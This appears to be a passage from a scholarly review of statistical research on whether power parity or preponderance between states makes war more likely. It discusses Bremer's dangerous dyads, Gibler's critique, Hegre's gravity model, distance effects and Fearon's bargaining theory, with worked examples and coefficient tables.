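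Garnham and Weede both count as evidence for the preponderance school, but their findings have different implications. If equality itself is dangerous, a state should become safer as it moves from parity to a lead of three to one. On Weede's evidence, it would gain little until its lead was close to ten to one. A regression that fits a straight line can't distinguish these possibilities. If the yearly risk of war were 1 percent at every ratio below ten to one and 0.3 percent above it, the fitted line would still slope steadily downwards. A researcher could easily conclude that a small lead makes a state slightly safer, when in this example it makes no difference.

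### Bremer's ranking of dangerous conditions

Bremer extended the comparison to all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. He divided the stronger state's capability by the weaker's and classed the difference in power as small (a ratio of up to three to one), medium (between three and ten to one) or large (more than ten to one). He called a large difference overwhelming preponderance. These groups let him look for a threshold like the one Weede had reported.

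He first compared how often war broke out in pairs with and without each of his seven characteristics, taken one at a time. The results generally matched what earlier writers had expected. War was more common between states that were close together, roughly equal in power, allied, undemocratic, economically advanced or highly militarized, and in pairs that included a major power.

When he estimated the influences together, the list changed. In order of declining importance, the conditions that made a pair prone to war were:

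1. The two states were contiguous.
2. They were not allied.
3. They did not have more advanced economies.
4. They were not democratic.
5. Neither had an overwhelming preponderance of power.
6. At least one was a major power.

The associations of alliances and economic development with war reversed once Bremer took the other conditions into account. Allied states had fought each other more often than unallied states in the simple comparison, but they fought less often after this adjustment. This is probably because neighbours are more likely both to form alliances and to fight. Distant states seldom do either, which lowers the rate of war among unallied states. High militarization dropped out of the list.

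The effect of relative power kept its direction but ranked fifth of six factors, well behind contiguity and also behind alliances, development and democracy. Bremer concluded that research priorities might be "seriously distorted" and that the idealist prescription for peace might be better than the realist one. The ranking suggests that political scientists had given relative power more attention than its influence on war deserved. It is less clearly evidence against realism, because alliances, a traditional realist tool, ranked second. States also tend to ally when they already get along, so signing a treaty with an enemy would probably reduce the risk of war less than the ranking implies.

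Preponderance ranks fifth but can still matter to a government, because a state can spend more on its army but cannot move away from its neighbours. The ranking also depends partly on how the researcher defines the categories, so it does not settle how much each condition contributes in general. If Bremer had set the threshold for preponderance at five to one or fifty to one, its rank could have changed.

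Bremer's result is also about pairs without overwhelming preponderance, which include pairs at four to one as well as exact equals. Like Weede's study, it is therefore better evidence that extreme inequality reduces war than that exact equality causes it.

Most wars can be between unequal states even if very unequal pairs go to war at a lower rate. In his 2017 article, Gibler credits Marc Hutchison with pointing out that most wars are fought between unequal states and coalitions. Suppose nine tenths of all dyad-years are unequal and the risk of war in them is half the risk in equal ones. Nine out of every eleven wars would still be between unequal states. A list of famous wars, whether between unequal or equal states, is therefore no argument for or against the preponderance school, because it leaves out the pairs that stayed at peace.

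### A dispute, its escalation and a war

Studies of "conflict" may examine the start of a dispute, the escalation of an existing dispute, or the start of a war. Researchers often cite all three together as evidence on parity, but relative power could affect each differently. For example, a very weak state might avoid nearly all disputes with a strong neighbour but refuse to back down in the few it enters.

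The chance of war in a year is roughly the chance of a dispute multiplied by the chance that the dispute becomes a war. The following figures are invented:

| | Equal pair | Ten-to-one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dispute in a year | 3% | 1% |
| Chance that a dispute becomes a war | 4% | 8% |
| Chance of a war in a year | 0.12% | 0.08% |

A study of all dyad-years would correctly find the equal pair more dangerous, whether it counted disputes or wars, while a study that started from a list of disputes would correctly find that pair safer.

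This may explain the most prominent result on the other side of the debate. Siverson and Tennefoss (1984), in *Power, Alliance, and the Escalation of International Conflict, 1815-1965*, examined 256 conflicts to see which escalated to reciprocated military action (both sides using force). Equality of power tended to restrain escalation when weak states also had an alliance with a major power. Earlier studies had mostly ignored what allies add to a state's strength, so including alliances was an improvement, and it answers part of the complaint that pairwise research studies states in isolation.

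Siverson and Tennefoss count a conflict as having escalated only if military action is reciprocated, which makes their result more surprising. If a strong state attacks and the weak state gives in without fighting back, the conflict does not count as having escalated, so unequal conflicts ought to look relatively safe. On the other hand, selection would leave mainly the more determined weak states in the data. Their finding is good evidence that a weak state with a powerful patron is less likely to fight once a conflict is under way, but much weaker evidence on whether equal states get into fewer conflicts.

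Two other studies from the 1980s found no significant relation between the distribution of power and war, according to Powell's survey of the literature. In 1983, Zeev Maoz published a study of how disputes ended between 1816 and 1976. In 1988, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman compared explanations based on the whole international system with explanations based on pairs of states.

Null results from lists of disputes are hard to interpret because the lists are short. In a sample of 256 conflicts, half between equal states and half between unequal ones, with about 30 percent escalating overall, chance alone could produce a difference of 11 percentage points between the two halves' escalation rates. A study of this size would usually miss a real difference of five points.

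The strongest claim for the danger of parity also comes from a study of states already in dispute. In *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, Moul (2003) argued that pairwise research had reduced two rich theories to a "misshapen question" and answered it with poor evidence. He said researchers had mixed balances of power with balances of terror, in which nuclear weapons deter both sides regardless of their industrial strength. They had also overlooked geography, alliances and the political incapacity of some governments, and had studied only pairs of states. After correcting for these problems, he found "very strong" evidence that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers in dispute.

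Each of Moul's corrections is reasonable. The government of nineteenth-century China, for example, clearly could not use the resources its country had on paper. But there are only about ten wars between major powers to study, so judging one or two of them differently could change the result considerably. Knowing which disputes became wars could also bias a researcher's decisions about which governments were incapable and which alliances counted.

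Moul's study and Siverson and Tennefoss's study both covered conflicts already under way, so the difference between onset and escalation cannot explain why their findings disagree. But Moul looked at great powers going to war, while Siverson and Tennefoss looked at conflicts in which both sides used force, including those involving weak states. Two great powers at parity might also behave differently from two small states at parity, or from a small state whose ally makes up for its weakness.

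Modelling onset and escalation together is a partial remedy. Miller's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* describes how the Heckman selection model spread among conflict researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The model has one equation for whether a dispute begins and another for whether it escalates, and the two can share unmeasured causes, such as a government's willingness to accept losses. If states that enter disputes despite poor odds are unusually determined, the model can in principle detect this and adjust the escalation equation. Paul Senese and John Vasquez used the approach in their work on the steps that lead to war.

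The adjustment works well only if the researcher can find a variable that affects whether disputes start but has no separate effect on whether they escalate. Such variables are scarce. Distance, for example, makes disputes less likely, but it also makes it harder to fight a war. Without a suitable variable, the results depend heavily on untestable assumptions about the unmeasured causes.

### Politically relevant pairs

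The choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of outcome. Many researchers leave out pairs that have almost no opportunity to fight. They call a pair *politically relevant* if the two states are contiguous or if at least one is a major power, since major powers can send forces far away. The software package peacesciencer applies this filter before running its version of Bremer's analysis.

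The filter discards more than nine tenths of the pairs. With 190 states there are 17,955 pairs. If seven of the states are major powers, the filter keeps the 1,302 pairs that include at least one of them, plus roughly 300 pairs that share a land border, some of which already include a major power. It discards slightly fewer if states separated by a short stretch of water count as contiguous.

Dropping distant pairs of minor powers also removes some wars from the data. For example, Colombia sent troops across the Pacific to fight North Korea in the Korean War. Leaving out this pair probably does little harm, because Colombia joined a war that others had started, but a study that drops such pairs no longer covers every war.

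The average risk rises because the discarded pairs were nearly all peaceful. The Cold War forecasting study covers only a selection of pairs, so its yearly risk of 3.2 percent is not comparable with a risk of a fraction of a percent among all pairs.

Most of the discarded pairs consist of two minor powers far apart. Some are nearly equal in power, such as two small states on different continents. Removing these peaceful pairs makes parity look more dangerous, probably rightly, because they were at peace for reasons unrelated to their relative strength.

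The rule about major powers also creates a bias. Most of the 1,302 pairs in the example match a major power with a much weaker state, often one thousands of miles away. Pairs such as the United States and Botswana, or Japan and Paraguay, count as politically relevant. These pairs are extremely unequal and almost always peaceful, so they make preponderance look pacifying even where the two governments have nothing to fight about. Controls for distance, contiguity and major-power status reduce this bias, but only to the extent that their effects are modeled correctly.

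Restricting the sample to neighbours, as Weede did, avoids this problem, but it excludes most conflicts between great powers and distant opponents, including many of the most unequal wars. The best practice is to report results for all pairs, for politically relevant pairs and for neighbours, and to trust a finding more if it appears in all three.

### Modern replications and the size of the effect

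Later researchers have had another half-century of data and better statistical methods. In *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*, Buhaug (2005) repeated Bremer's analysis with updated data and tested whether Bremer's findings depended on his statistical model, which was by then unconventional. Observations of the same pair of states were clearly related over time, but logistic regression, survival models and a method designed for repeated observations all gave relatively similar results.

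The main exception was democracy. Bremer had found that democracies were more peaceful in general, not only towards each other, but whether this held depended on which measure of democracy Buhaug used. Democracy's fourth place in Bremer's ranking is therefore less secure, and how it compares with preponderance depends on the choice of data.

The peacesciencer version covers 1816 to 2010 and is closer to a modern extension than a strict replication. It predicts the start of a militarized dispute, not a war, and includes only politically relevant pairs. The model includes land borders, major-power status, defence pacts, and the lower of the two states' levels of democracy, income and militarization. It measures relative power as the weaker state's CINC score divided by the stronger's, which is 1 at parity, 0.5 at two to one, 0.1 at ten to one and 0.01 at a hundred to one. Leads smaller than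 tenfold take up nearly all of this range, so a model that is linear in the ratio provides little evidence on whether a hundredfold lead is safer than a tenfold one.

The code also divides the continuous variables, including relative power and democracy, by two standard deviations so that their coefficients can be roughly compared with the coefficient for a land border, which a pair either has or lacks. If half of all pairs had a border, the standard deviation of that variable would be 0.5, and moving from no border to a border would be a change of two standard deviations. After rescaling, a one-unit change in power or democracy is also a change of two standard deviations, which is a large but ordinary difference.

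The first analysis in *The Balance of Power and War* treats each state in a pair as a possible initiator. Its coefficients can be used to work out how much relative power matters compared with other conditions. The table converts them into changes in the odds that state A starts a militarized confrontation with state B.

| Change, with the other conditions held constant | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
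| A is ten times as strong as B, not equal to it | 1.21 |
| A is a hundred times as strong as B, not equal to it | 1.47 |
| A and B are contiguous by land or across a limited stretch of water | 23 |
| At least one of them is a major power | 3.0 |
| Their capitals are twice as far apart | 0.88 |
| They have gone twenty years without a confrontation, not zero | 0.11 |

Contiguity has by far the largest effect. Even a hundredfold advantage in power matters much less than having a major power in the pair or a recent history of confrontation. The estimate for relative power is still highly statistically significant, at about ten times its standard error, because with so many observations even a small effect can be distinguished from zero.

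For two contiguous minor powers with capitals 1,000 kilometres apart and twenty years of peace behind them, the model puts each state's chance of starting a confrontation with the other in a given year at 0.40 percent if they are equally strong. If one is ten times as strong, its chance rises to 0.49 percent and the weaker state's falls to 0.33 percent, so the combined risk rises only from 0.80 to 0.82 percent. If the two states were not contiguous but otherwise the same, each state's chance at parity would be less than 0.02 percent.

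The small rise in the combined risk results from the form of the model and is not evidence that inequality causes conflict. The model has only one coefficient for the logarithm of the power ratio, so a change in the ratio that raises the odds for one state must lower them by the same factor for the other. Multiplying one small risk by 1.21 and dividing an equal one by 1.21 gives a slightly larger total. If very unequal pairs were much more peaceful, this model could not show it. The chapter's second analysis, which enters each pair once and shows fewer confrontations between unequal states, is the better guide to the overall risk.

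The chapter calls the effect of power negligible in both analyses, partly because it calculates predicted risks for an average pair of states. Such a pair are not neighbours and almost never fight, so even doubling their risk would barely show on a graph. The same proportional change could matter for neighbours with a recent dispute. The effect is still small compared with the attention it has received.

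Comparing a very large lead with joint democracy is harder because the chapter's model omits regime type. Lists of wars allow a rough comparison. Wars between two established democracies have been extremely rare, or absent on stricter definitions. Wars between states with a capability ratio above ten to one have not been so rare, and include the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. A very large lead therefore does not rule out war. Part of the contrast may be due to chance, however, because there were few democracies before 1945 and so few pairs that could have fought.

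Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, objects that studies treat all balanced pairs as alike, even though two great powers and two very poor states can both have a capability share of 0.5. He argues that the risk of war between roughly equal states depends on their uncertainty about how much a war would cost. If he is right, the average risk at parity combines some dangerous pairs with many that are fairly safe, and a single coefficient for the capability ratio describes neither group well.

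The contrast in danger between extremely unequal pairs of states and all other pairs has held up better than the claim that danger rises steadily as states approach exact parity. *Power, Parity, and Place* notes that the debate still continues, and some researchers doubt that the power ratio is the right thing to study. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, finds that the size of two countries and the distance between them matter more, and Gibler attributes the whole relation between parity and disputes to the circumstances in which states entered the international system.

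## Whether the link between parity and conflict is causal

The same underlying cause can make two states equal in power and likely to fight, in which case changing the balance of power between them would not reduce conflict. Gibler argues that a shared cause of this kind explains the whole relationship between parity and conflict. Neighbouring countries often became independent at about the same time and developed in similar ways, so they have similar capabilities, and they also have borders to fight over. Other critics accept that relative power matters but think most studies have misjudged its effect by leaving out either the size of the two states or the distance between them.

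### Why equal states are often neighbours

Gibler finds that between 1816 and 2001 a state's CINC score moved by more than 0.02 from one year to the next only 83 times in about 14,000 state-years. Some of these changes were connected with wars, and nearly all of those came during or after the war. Sudden shifts in measured power are therefore more often a result of war than a sign that one is coming.

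But 0.02 is a high threshold. With 190 states, the average score is about 0.005, so an average state could quadruple its strength in a year without being counted. The 83 changes are therefore good evidence that great powers' scores are stable, but weak evidence about small states. Gibler's next finding covers small states better because it concerns shares. A pair's capability share in its first year largely determines its share in later years, so a pair that starts out unequal usually stays unequal.

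New states joining the system might have distorted these comparisons, since every score is a share of a world total. Gibler checks this in an appendix and finds only ten years in which the new members together held more than 1 percent of the world's capabilities. The largest case after 1816 is 1860, when China and one other state entered with 20 percent between them. The existing members' scores fell by about a fifth on average, a large drop for a great power, although Gibler spreads the 20 percent over all 46 members and calls the effect on each one small. But because the scores all fell by a roughly similar proportion, the ratio between any two existing members changed much less, and his argument depends on that ratio.

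If capability shares are nearly fixed from the start, the next step is to explain where they start. Gibler's answer is geography. Among pairs of states that entered the system in the same year, 14 percent share a land border. Among pairs that entered in different years, only 1.4 percent do. The average capability share differs in the same way:

| | No shared land border | Shared land border |
|---|---|---|
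| Entered in different years | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Entered in the same year | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A share of 0.86 means a lead of about six to one, and a share of 0.75 means a lead of three to one. Neighbours that entered together are therefore closer to parity than distant states that entered at different times, though three to one is still some way from parity.

Four of the wars fought closest to parity, in 1876, 1885, 1906 and 1969, were between Central American states. These states emerged from the same colonial territory, with similar economies and small populations. Their equality may have contributed to the wars, but they were also neighbours with weak governments and a long history of interfering in each other's politics. They might have fought as often if one had been five times as strong as the others.

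When the balance of capability within each pair of countries rarely changes, the evidence that parity causes conflict is weaker, because researchers mostly have to compare one pair with another. Israel and Syria, for example, differ from the United States and Haiti in many ways besides relative power. Parity could still affect the risk of war, since a constant condition can have effects, just as a mountain range between two countries can keep them at peace even though it never moves.

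### Adding the other explanations to the model

Gibler then tests whether parity still predicts disputes once a model accounts for these differences. The basic model uses the capability share, alliances, joint democracy, contiguity and years of peace to predict the start of a militarized dispute in 650,557 dyad-years. In this model, parity is associated with more disputes. Gibler reports that the association disappears when the model also includes any one of the following: an indicator for three pairs of rivals with many disputes, an indicator for pairs that include a tiny island state, or a set of indicators for region and for entering the system in the same year.

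The appendix repeats the analysis with capability shares adjusted for distance. The last column of the table below uses each coefficient to calculate the odds of a dispute at a lead of 99 to 1, divided by the odds at parity. A figure of 1 would mean the lead makes no difference.

| Added to the basic model | Coefficient on the share | Standard error | Relative odds at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.304 | 0.150 | 0.86 |
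| Three rival pairs | −0.049 | 0.156 | 0.98 |
| Small islands | −0.078 | 0.151 | 0.96 |
| Region and same year of entry | −0.269 | 0.153 | 0.88 |
| The pair's share at entry | −0.668 | 0.229 | 0.72 |
| Share at entry, and rivalry | −0.358 | 0.237 | 0.84 |

The effect was small even before any additions. Moving from exact equality to a 99-to-1 lead lowered the odds of a dispute by only 14 percent. By comparison, the odds for the three rival pairs were nearly six times what the rest of the model would predict, and the odds for pairs with a small island were about 3 percent of those for other pairs.

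The island result is the easiest to accept. Most tiny island states are far weaker than nearly every other state and have neither the means nor much reason to fight any of them. They add thousands of peaceful, extremely unequal dyad-years to the data, which make preponderance seem to prevent conflict, as pairs like the United States and Botswana do.

The three rival pairs are harder to interpret. Few pairs are near exact parity, so one pair with many disputes can strongly affect the results. Syria and Israel had eight disputes in years when their capability share was 0.50, and the United States and Russia had fourteen when theirs was 0.54 or 0.55. It is reasonable to distrust a general law that depends on three pairs out of more than 21,000. But a supporter of the preponderance school could answer that the theory predicts intense rivalries between equals, and that giving those pairs their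 own indicator removes its best cases. A fair conclusion is that parity is not dangerous for most pairs, though it may have been for those three.

The result for region and time of entry is weaker than Gibler suggests. In the distance-adjusted version, adding them moves the coefficient only from −0.304 to −0.269. The estimate loses statistical significance because it was barely significant before, and it falls from 2.03 to 1.76 times its standard error. The same thing happens when Gibler divides the weaker state's score by the stronger's, where the coefficient falls from 0.148 to 0.113 and so keeps about three quarters of its size. In these two versions, at least, the explanation in his article's title accounts for only a modest part of the parity effect. The islands and the three rival pairs account for most of it.

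A statistically insignificant coefficient also does not mean that the effect is zero. With the three pairs accounted for, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of a 99-to-1 lead runs from a 16 percent reduction in the odds of a dispute to a 13 percent increase. That range still includes the original estimate, but it rules out a large effect in either direction, which is perhaps the more useful finding.

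Gibler also tests 1816 to 1939 separately, because several well-known wars between equals date from that period. Again he finds no sign that parity leads to disputes. This test has only 107,724 dyad-years, and its margin of error is wider, ranging at 99 to 1 from a 19 percent reduction in disputes to a 32 percent increase. Relative power is significant in only one version, which accounts for rivalry and for each pair's share at entry, and in that version unequal pairs have more disputes.

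### Whether rivalry comes first

The last two rows of the earlier table concern changes within a pair. Once the model includes a pair's share at entry, the coefficient on its current share roughly doubles, to −0.668. A pair that has moved closer to parity since entering the system is therefore more prone to disputes than one that has not moved. This is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison between Israel and Haiti, because fixed features of a pair, such as its location, are less likely to explain it.

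Gibler thinks that hostility leads to parity, rather than parity to hostility. When two governments become rivals, the weaker one has a reason to build up its army, raise taxes and industrialise, which moves the pair towards parity. The rivalry also produces disputes. He tests this by adding an indicator for rivalry. One of his models uses the unadjusted capability share and measures how far each pair has moved from its starting point. Without the indicator, a move of 0.1 towards parity is associated with about 13 percent higher odds of a dispute. With it, the increase is 4 percent and no longer statistically significant.

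This does not settle which came first. If parity causes disputes, and two governments come to regard each other as rivals after several of them, then rivalry is one of the steps by which parity leads to conflict, and including it in the model would hide part of parity's effect. If rivalry began first and the arms build-up followed, including it is correct. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to check whether the weaker state in each pair began to catch up before or after the two governments became hostile. Both probably happened. Pakistan armed against India from the start because of a quarrel that began with partition, whereas Germany and Britain were not obviously rivals until German industry and the German navy had grown.

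### Counting the wars

Most disputes are minor, so Gibler turns to interstate wars. He counts 12 fought near parity and 29 near preponderance, and concludes that war has no relationship with parity. The appendix lists the stronger side's share of the combined capability in each war, and his count matches that list if "near parity" means a share of up to 0.60 and "near preponderance" means 0.90 or more. Another 53 entries lie in between, with one war entered twice.

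These two bands are equally wide when measured as shares, but not as ratios. The lower band covers leads of up to 1.5 to 1, while the upper one runs from 9 to 1 to more than 160 to 1, the imbalance in the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan. The apparent excess of unequal wars disappears when the same wars are sorted into the categories Bremer used. There are then 34 wars at ratios of up to 3 to 1, 33 between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1, and 27 above 10 to 1.

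The more serious problem is that the count, like any list of wars, leaves out the pairs of states that stayed at peace. There were 2.4 times as many wars near preponderance as near parity. If there were more than 2.4 times as many pairs near preponderance, a pair near parity would have the higher risk of war.

Gibler gives average shares but not the number of pairs in each band. The table shows estimates of those numbers, which assume that the logarithms of states' scores follow a bell curve, with its width chosen to match his averages of about 0.86 for all pairs and 0.80 for pairs with a land border.

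| Comparison | Pairs near parity | Pairs near preponderance | Risk near parity, relative to preponderance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, all wars | 9% | 53% | 2.4 |
| Pairs with a land border, all wars | 14% | 33% | 1.0 |
| Pairs with a land border, without distant wars | 14% | 33% | 1.5 |

For all pairs, the calculation makes war more than twice as likely near parity, the reverse of Gibler's conclusion. But many of the unequal pairs had no opportunity to fight, which is the problem he identified with islands. Using the distribution for neighbours removes most of those pairs, and the difference in risk vanishes. However, this overstates the risk for unequal neighbours. All twelve wars near parity involved neighbours, but about ten of the 29 unequal wars were fought by a power with no border near the fighting, such as Britain in Egypt in 1882 or the United States in Vietnam. Without those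 ten, neighbours near parity are about one and a half times as likely to go to war as unequal neighbours.

These figures are rough, and a bell curve is only an approximation, but they show how much the answer depends on which peaceful pairs are included in the comparison. Gibler's count refutes the idea that wars are typically fought between equals, but it can't show that equal and unequal pairs are equally likely to go to war.

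Gibler also adds up the capabilities of all the states on each side. This makes sense for describing a war but less sense for explaining why it began. His list dates the First World War to 1917 and the Second to 1941, when the United States joined, so the shares of 0.73 and 0.66 appear to describe coalitions that did not exist when the fighting started. His result doesn't depend on this summing, however. Among wars with only one state on each side, seven were near parity and seventeen near preponderance, almost exactly the same proportion as in the full list.

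Which wars count as near parity depends on the measure. Only six of the twelve wars near parity on CINC scores were also near parity on military spending. In the 1929 war between China and the Soviet Union over Manchuria, the stronger side had 0.51 of the combined capability but 0.96 of the military spending. Anyone who thinks governments compare armies rather than steel output and population would rank that war among the most unequal.

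### Large states fight more

Gibler treats relative power as a by-product of geography. Hegre objects that the standard models measure the ratio of power between two states and mostly ignore how large the states are. Large states are better able to fight because they can send forces further, and they have more reasons to fight because they have interests in more places. Hegre therefore borrows the "gravity model", which the linguist George Zipf proposed for social interactions. In its simplest form, interaction between two places is proportional to the product of their sizes divided by the distance between them. Economists use the model to predict trade. Hegre applies it to militarized conflict and argues that size and distance have a stronger relationship with conflict than anything else found in studies of pairs of states.

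*Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?* argues that leaving out size also distorts research on trade and peace. Large, close countries both trade more and fight more, so a model without size mixes the effect of trade with the effect of being large. The ratio of power has a similar problem, because a pair with a very high ratio usually contains a large state. If large states fight more, very unequal pairs will look more dangerous than the ratio alone would make them.

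In Hegre's results, a higher ratio goes with less conflict, as the preponderance school expects. But size raises the risk by more than the ratio lowers it, so an increase in the power of one state alone makes conflict more likely. A simple version of the model shows how both can be true. Let S be the size of the stronger state, W the size of the weaker one and D the distance between them:

ln(odds of conflict) = a + b(ln S + ln W) − r ln(S/W) − d ln D

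Here b is the effect of size and r is the pacifying effect of inequality. The table compares three ways the capabilities of two initially equal states might change. It uses b = 0.3 and r = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration.

| Change | Effect of the ratio | Effect of size | Combined change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state grows tenfold | × 0.79 | × 2.0 | × 1.6 |
| One state shrinks to a tenth | × 0.79 | × 0.5 | × 0.4 |
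| Both states grow tenfold | none | × 4.0 | × 4.0 |

The first two changes produce the same ten-to-one lead, but growth raises the odds of conflict by 60 percent and decline lowers them by 60 percent. A government that seeks peace through preponderance nearly always plans to achieve it by growing. Many of the peaceful unequal pairs are unequal only because one member is tiny, so the correlation between inequality and peace is a poor guide to what would happen if such a government grew.

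A regression in *Peace and Conflict Studies* (2014) allows a similar calculation with estimated coefficients, although it measures size only by whether a pair includes a major power. For the onset of conflict, the coefficient is −0.112 on the logarithm of the capability ratio and 0.356 on major-power status. If the logarithm is natural and one of two equal minor powers becomes a major power with a tenfold lead, the change in the ratio multiplies the odds of onset by 0.77 and the change in status multiplies them by 1.43. Together, these changes raise the odds by about 10 percent. The two effects would cancel out at a lead of about 24 to 1.

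When the same study counts only uses of force, the coefficient on major-power status falls to 0.061, which is not statistically significant, and the odds drop by about a quarter. So major powers may get into more confrontations without being much more likely to use force in any given pair. On these estimates, Hegre's warning applies more to the start of disputes than to violence.

The division between ratio and size is also partly a matter of description. The logarithm of the ratio is ln S minus ln W, so a regression that includes both states' sizes cannot also estimate a separate effect for the ratio. It can estimate the effect of each state's size, which in the example above is b − r, or 0.2, for the stronger state and b + r, or 0.4, for the weaker one. Saying that inequality is pacifying means that the weaker state's size adds more to the risk than the stronger state's does. The stronger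 state's growth can still increase the risk, as it does in this example.

Hegre's argument is about what happens when one state grows, but if Gibler is right that capabilities rarely change much, the data contain few cases of rapid growth, and most of the estimate must come from comparing large states with small ones. Russia has more disputes than Finland, but it also has far more neighbours and a different history, so it isn't clear that Finland would behave like Russia if its economy and army grew to the same size.

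Part of the size effect may also come from adding disputes together. Suppose a country has one dispute a decade with each of two small neighbours, and the neighbours then merge. If nothing else changes, the country will have two disputes a decade with the larger state. In a regression, size would appear to double the risk, even though no government had become more aggressive. This matters less when a state grows through technology or industry, because that growth doesn't combine the disputes of separate states. For that kind of growth, Hegre has to rely on his other claim, that power gives governments more means and reasons to fight.

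### Power at a distance

Gibler and Hegre both assign each pair of states one power ratio per year. But a state's power fades with distance from home (the loss-of-strength gradient), so the ratio differs from place to place. An army near its own capital has short supply lines and friendly territory behind it, but 2,000 kilometres away it has to guard its convoys and leave garrisons along the route.

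In a simple example, states A and B have capitals 1,000 kilometres apart. A starts with ten times B's strength, and each state loses half its strength for every 200 kilometres it has to travel. At B's capital, A has only a thirty-second of its original strength, and B is more than three times as strong as A. The two are equal about 830 kilometres from A's capital. A is therefore stronger over most of the distance between them but could not expect to conquer B. A would need a lead of 32 to 1 to match B at B's capital. With a lead of 100 to 1, A would be about three times as strong as B even there, and B could not match A anywhere near home.

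M. Patrick Hulme, Erik Gartzke, Alex Braithwaite and Lauren Gilbert argue in *Power, Parity, and Place* that the question of whether parity or preponderance causes conflict is incomplete without specifying where. A country with ten times its rival's national power can dominate it completely if the two are neighbours, but can be only roughly its equal at the far end of a long supply route.

The research behind the article goes back well over a decade. An earlier version began with a bargaining model, which predicted that two states are most likely to fight where their strengths, after discounting for distance, are about equal. To test this, the researchers added a location to each observation, which then covered a pair of states in a given year at a particular place, with one state as the possible initiator. Because this would have produced about 100 billion observations, they kept all the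 locations where disputes had occurred, drew a random sample of the rest, and corrected the estimates for the sampling. Disputes were most likely at locations of rough local parity.

The difference between national and local strength could explain why some very unequal states fight. On CINC scores, the United States and its allies had 98 percent of the two sides' combined capability in the Vietnam War, but they were fighting across the Pacific while North Vietnam was fighting at home. Researchers who use national scores would count the war as a failure of preponderance to keep the peace, though it might look much closer to parity if they measured local strength.

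The finding is less helpful for explaining whether a dispute happens at all. Armies advance until they meet a force that can stop them, so much of the fighting in a war will take place where the two sides are about equal, whatever caused the war. Local parity would then predict where conflict occurs without causing it. Gartzke has reached a similar conclusion in related work, finding that capabilities mainly predict where disputes occur, while the compatibility of two governments' interests better predicts whether they occur.

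Measuring distance is also difficult. Many studies use the distance between capitals, which puts the United States and Mexico about 3,000 kilometres apart although they share a long border. For the Mexican-American War of 1846, a gradient based on that distance would greatly reduce the estimated strength that either side could bring to a battle in Texas. Roads, railways, aircraft and overseas bases also change the rate of loss, so a country with bases around the world may lose little strength over distances that would have exhausted a nineteenth-century army.

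Gibler's distance-adjusted results, in the earlier table, only partly answer this argument. He gives each pair a single share, adjusted for the distance between the two states, whereas the later work compares many places for the same pair. His test shows only that correcting national scores for distance does not restore the parity effect once his other controls are included.

### Whether a state could make peace by growing stronger

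The claim that preponderance causes peace means that a given pair of states would have fewer conflicts if one of them gained a large lead. The studies above undermine that claim to different degrees. Gibler's island result removes much of the evidence for it, because much of the peace between unequal states is between pairs that could never have fought. His evidence on rivalry also means that letting a lead shrink would not necessarily make war more likely, because hostility may have caused the narrowing in the cases he studied. But his estimates are compatible with a modest pacifying effect, as is his war count when adjusted for the number of pairs.

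Hegre agrees that unequal pairs of states are more peaceful, but his objection weakens the case for seeking preponderance. If he is right about size, a state that builds up its power faces a higher risk of conflict with each potential opponent, even as its lead over them widens. Seeking preponderance would then be bad policy even if the balance-of-power school is wrong that equality brings peace. The argument about distance makes the policy harder to apply, because a government would have to know how strong it is at the place in dispute. An advantage that deters a neighbour may not deter a state on another continent.

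The later finding in *The Balance of Power and War* that unequal pairs have fewer confrontations does not resolve the disagreement with Gibler. The model behind it has no indicator for island states, region, time of entry or rivalry, so it does not test his argument that such factors explain the pattern.

A more convincing test would follow pairs of states in which one gained a large lead for reasons unrelated to their quarrel, such as the discovery of oil, and compare them with similar pairs in which neither did. Few such cases exist. Rapid changes in a lead have often resulted from a war or an arms race, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the change in power from the effect of the hostility between the two states.

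## How bargaining could lead to war at parity or at preponderance

Few states in the record gained a large lead for reasons unrelated to their quarrels, so researchers also need a theory of why two governments would fight. Older work mostly looked for a motive, such as the wish to forestall a rising rival, and Lake and Wan (2025) describe how analysts treated finding one as a sufficient explanation. But most pairs of states that could fight stay at peace, so many governments with a motive for war must have accepted an alternative to it.

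### Why a costly war is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops two governments from reaching a settlement. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let cA and cB be the costs of fighting for each state, as fractions of what the territory is worth to it. A can expect p − cA from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. Both therefore prefer peace to war if A's share of the territory is anywhere between

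p − cA and p + cB

In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both gain from any split that gives A more than $30 and less than $70. If A's chance of winning rises to 75 percent, the range moves to between $55 and $95, which is still $40 wide. At 90 percent, B would expect to lose $10 by fighting and would be better off letting A take the full $100.

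A deal that both sides prefer to war therefore exists at parity and at preponderance. A strong state that expects to gain from war could gain more by taking a similar share without the cost of fighting, so the expected gain alone does not explain why it fights. The costs cA and cB are relative to the stakes, so if a territory becomes twice as valuable and the war costs the same, they halve and the range of acceptable deals narrows. A very strong state probably also expects lower costs from war, which would narrow the range further.

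Fearon's argument assumes that governments don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide what they are disputing. Governments can usually offer money or concessions on another issue, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, even if the dispute itself looks indivisible, like the quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon therefore finds two other explanations for war more convincing than indivisibility. One is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal once the other has grown stronger. The other is private information, which can cause war even if the balance of power never changes.

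### Uncertainty about who would win

Blainey's argument that wars begin when governments disagree about their relative strength fits easily into this framework. If A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, no deal can satisfy both when

p + r > 1 + cA + cB

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 95 percent, the two estimates add up to 145 percent. No deal would have satisfied both governments unless they expected their combined losses from fighting to equal at least 45 percent of the value of what was at stake.

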